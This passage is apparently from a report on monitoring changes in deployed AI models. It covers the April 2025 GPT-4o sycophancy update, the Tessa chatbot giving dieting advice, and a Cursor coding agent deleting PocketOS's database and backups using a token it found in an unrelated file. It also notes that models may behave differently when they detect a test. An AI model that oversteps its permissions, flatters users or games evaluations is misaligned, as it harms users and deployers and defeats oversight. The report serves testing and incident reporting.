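| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six months for generally available models. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement gives no reason. Fine-tuned versions are shut down with the model they came from, so a hospital with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it in January 2027. By then, OpenAI will no longer accept a job to train a replacement.

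Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each model, usually a year after release (9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2). A hospital could reasonably plan for one forced change a year, with two months to test the replacement. At five minutes a summary, a physician would need about 50 hours to review both versions' summaries of 300 charts, which is feasible for a large hospital but hard for a small one. Retirement dates may differ if the hospital gets the model through Amazon or Google, because some cloud services set their own.

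Notice of a model's retirement doesn't cover smaller changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A hospital that had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned pages in those three days would have had results for a version no longer in use, even though the model's name was the same.

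Some model names, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", are meant to refer to different models over time. "chat-latest" always points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users, and OpenAI switched the model behind it in August, October and November 2026. OpenAI recommends specific named models for products in regular use. A deployer that uses "chat-latest" instead can't know how long its test results will remain valid.

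Developers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A hospital that had tested its summariser at a low temperature would have to repeat the test without that control when it moved to the new version. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems because the copy on a hospital's own computers stays the same until the hospital changes it.

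### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer's own tests can also miss a change in behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of how this happened.

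The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas flattery harms ordinary users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect with a model that flatters them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to launch it.

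By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for roughly five days. A deployer that ran its control cases once a month would have had about a one in six chance of running them in that time. Even a daily run would have missed the fault unless some cases tested for flattery.

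The update was to ChatGPT, so an organisation whose staff used ChatGPT directly would have received it without choosing to. Products built on a fixed version of GPT-4o probably did not receive it. Products that used "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI points to newer versions over time, might have received it, but OpenAI's account does not cover products built on its models.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to tell users about even subtle updates. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI accepts that its tests will not catch everything, so deployers still need a way to notice unannounced changes in behaviour.

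### Tessa and the missing test

In that case one company made the change and could reverse it. Responsibility is harder to trace when several organisations build parts of a product. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, involved a charity, academic researchers and a software company.

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded the creation of the chatbot Tessa in 2018. According to Gizmodo, two behavioural health researchers guided the work and a company now called Cass developed the software. The version the researchers tested could only choose from prewritten replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, which ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added generative AI in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". Tessa could then write new replies.

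In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to advise her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

Cass made the upgrade itself. Its chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms. The researchers' evidence applied only to the scripted version, and Michigan Public's report doesn't mention anyone testing the upgraded version before the public used it.

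There had also been warnings. In October 2022, NEDA forwarded screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass said the advice came from the prewritten script, but one of the researchers denied that her team had written it, so the parties disagreed even about who had written the fixed replies.

CLIA deals with part of this problem by requiring the laboratory's director to approve, sign and date every change in procedure before staff use it. A similar clause in NEDA's contract would have given one named person the chance to ask what the upgrade did and who had tested it, but only if Cass had reported the change.

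NEDA could also have checked for itself. A scripted chatbot has a finite list of replies, so a single reply not on the list would have shown that something had changed. A volunteer could have compared replies with the list in a few minutes a week.

### A coding agent with three suppliers

Agents make these combinations more dangerous because they can act on other companies' systems. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

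Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the PocketOS founder's account. An AI agent was doing a routine task on a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

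Several safeguards should have prevented this, and each had a gap.

| Safeguard | Who provided it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | Cursor and PocketOS | The agent did not follow them |
| Limited access | PocketOS, using Railway's tokens | A token created for managing web addresses could delete databases |
| A 48-hour period to undo deletions | Railway | It covered deletions from the website's dashboard, but not direct requests from software |
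| Backups | Railway | The same request removed them from view |

Crane quotes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can give a plausible explanation afterwards that isn't the real cause. One rule it quoted concerned commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent had deleted the volume another way, which whoever wrote the rule may not have foreseen.

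The companies disagree about whether Railway's customers could limit what a token could do. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour undo period to requests from software.

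According to Crane, Railway's chief executive replied to the first report with "We have evals for this". Railway may well have tested its own agent and dashboard, and Anthropic and Cursor had their own products to test. Testing these products separately would not necessarily show what Cursor's agent would do with a powerful Railway token on a PocketOS computer.

Only the organisation that connects the parts can test the whole combination. PocketOS could have set up a dummy database and a dummy token, given the agent a faulty login and watched what it did. But the result would soon have been out of date, because if four suppliers each change their part once a month, the combination changes nearly once a week. For actions this destructive, limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as the undo period, are therefore a better defence than repeated testing.

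CLIA avoids some of this by forbidding laboratories to mix components from different batches of a reagent kit unless the maker allows it. The Nanjing laboratory mixed them deliberately after the fault appeared. Its creatinine assay used two reagents, and by swapping them one at a time the staff found that only one caused the fault. A deployer that keeps its old versions could trace a fault the same way, by changing the model, the prompt and each tool one at a time.

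### Faults too rare for one deployer to see

Suppose a summariser omits a drug allergy once in every 10,000 summaries. A small hospital that produces ten summaries a day has about a 31% chance of at least one such error in a year, and its staff would probably treat one as a fluke. Across 500 such hospitals, the summariser would make about 180 of these errors a year. If staff noticed and reported only one in ten, anyone collecting the reports would have about 18 cases with the same pattern.

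Slow changes can be just as hard to see from one site. *Calibration*, an article about medical laboratories, describes a Norwegian study that followed glucose results for more than seven years. The results rose in both people with diabetes and people presumed healthy. The rise came from differences between reagent batches that the manufacturer had not corrected, not from patients becoming sicker.

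Comparing each batch only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. If each batch reads 1% higher than the last and the laboratory accepts differences of up to 3%, every batch will pass, but after ten changes the results will be about 10% too high. A hospital that compares each new model only with the previous one runs the same risk. It should also keep the scores and summaries from its original check and compare each new model with those.

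### Who reports incidents to whom

In the United States, the new reporting arrangements of 2026 mostly cover reports from developers to governments. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load.

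A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. NIST and two security agencies also published practices for handling incidents, but these are voluntary.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). These laws depend heavily on what counts as an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. In November, California published next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

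The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents. But a tool that only summarises notes may fall outside those rules, in which case a hospital that finds an allergy missing from a summary may have no duty under them to tell anyone.

Public databases collect some cases, mainly from press reports. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS incident through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor also lists it, as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with an AI-written summary that mentions significant data loss but not the later recovery. These databases are useful for dramatic failures, but they will rarely include an error such as a missing line in a discharge summary, because newspapers are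 unlikely to report it.

A hospital needs a way to report ordinary faults to its software supplier, and the supplier needs a way to pass those reports on to the model's developer. Each report should include the exact model version, the prompt, the tools and a copy of the input with patients' details removed. Warnings also have to reach other customers, who may have the same fault without knowing it. The number of reports doesn't give an error rate, because 20 reports from a million summaries suggest a much lower rate than 20 from a thousand.

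### A proficiency scheme for deployers

Sending the same test cases to every site would provide that missing rate. Medical laboratories already do this through proficiency testing, and hospitals that summarise charts with AI might do it as follows.

Three times a year, an organiser would send 20 test charts to each of 50 hospitals. For each chart, physicians would already have agreed on five facts that a summary must include, such as an allergy or a recent change of medicine. Each hospital would load the charts into its records system as test patients, produce the summaries in the usual way, and return them unedited with the model version and settings. Graders would then check each summary for the five facts without knowing which hospital had sent it.

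Each hospital would have a score out of 100 facts. Suppose a typical hospital's summaries miss three. A hospital with that true error rate would miss ten or more only about once in 1,000 rounds, so a score that bad would be a good reason to investigate. Among 50 such hospitals, the chance that at least one would miss ten or more in a given round is about 4%. A hospital with a true error rate of 10% would miss ten or more in about 55% of rounds, and at least once in three rounds about 91% of the time. These figures treat the facts as independent, but real omissions may cluster in difficult charts.

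The comparison would also help locate the fault. If all the hospitals with one product missed the same allergy, the supplier would need to fix it. If only one did, the likely cause would be its own settings or records system. The organiser could run the charts weekly on the supplier's standard version too, since three rounds a year would miss a change as brief as the GPT-4o update.

Grading 1,000 summaries at five minutes each would take only about 83 hours, or less than two hours per hospital. The scheme could also include harmful requests and letters with planted instructions, and software could partly grade the responses. The most informative charts would be difficult ones, like the weakly stained tumour sample in the British PD-L1 scheme, because every hospital might get a perfect score on easy charts.

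Unlike a laboratory assay, a model can learn the answers to a proficiency test if its developer trains it on the test charts. With a closed model, every test chart passes through the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The test's organiser could require contracts that forbid training on the charts, and write new charts for each round. It could also reuse a few old charts to check for leaks. If a model did much better on those than on new charts of similar difficulty, the old ones had probably leaked.

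A model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Cursor's research lead said of Composer 2. This is probably a bigger problem for harmful requests than for summaries, which give the model less reason to change its behaviour. The organiser could base its test charts on real ones, copy their untidy formatting, and have hospitals run them among ordinary work. To check whether the test charts pass as real, it could mix 50 of them with 50 real charts and ask a model to pick out the tests. A score between 40 and 60 out of 100 would be consistent with guessing, although a model might still recognise a test without reporting it. Staff could also recognise the test charts, so the hospital should return the model's output before anyone corrects it.

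**Confidentiality.** Charts based on real patients are harder for a model to recognise as tests but riskier for privacy. Even without names, an unusual combination of illnesses can identify someone. Invented charts are safer, and a mixture may be the best compromise. Hospitals may also fear that a bad score will be used against them in a lawsuit. The organiser could send each hospital its own score privately and publish results only by product and version, though a regulator would probably want to see repeated failures. Suppliers would also have to agree, because some providers' terms forbid the harmful requests the scheme would send.

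Parts of such a scheme already exist. NIST's ARIA pilot ran the same tests on several organisations' applications, but it did not compare many sites using the same application. ADLM's call in July 2026 for proficiency testing of AI suggests that laboratory medicine did not yet have a well-established scheme of this kind.

A deployer like NEDA would be harder to include, because few organisations run a chatbot for eating disorders. The organiser could still send the same questions to mental health chatbots from different companies. Maxwell's opening question, which asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, would have been a good one to send.
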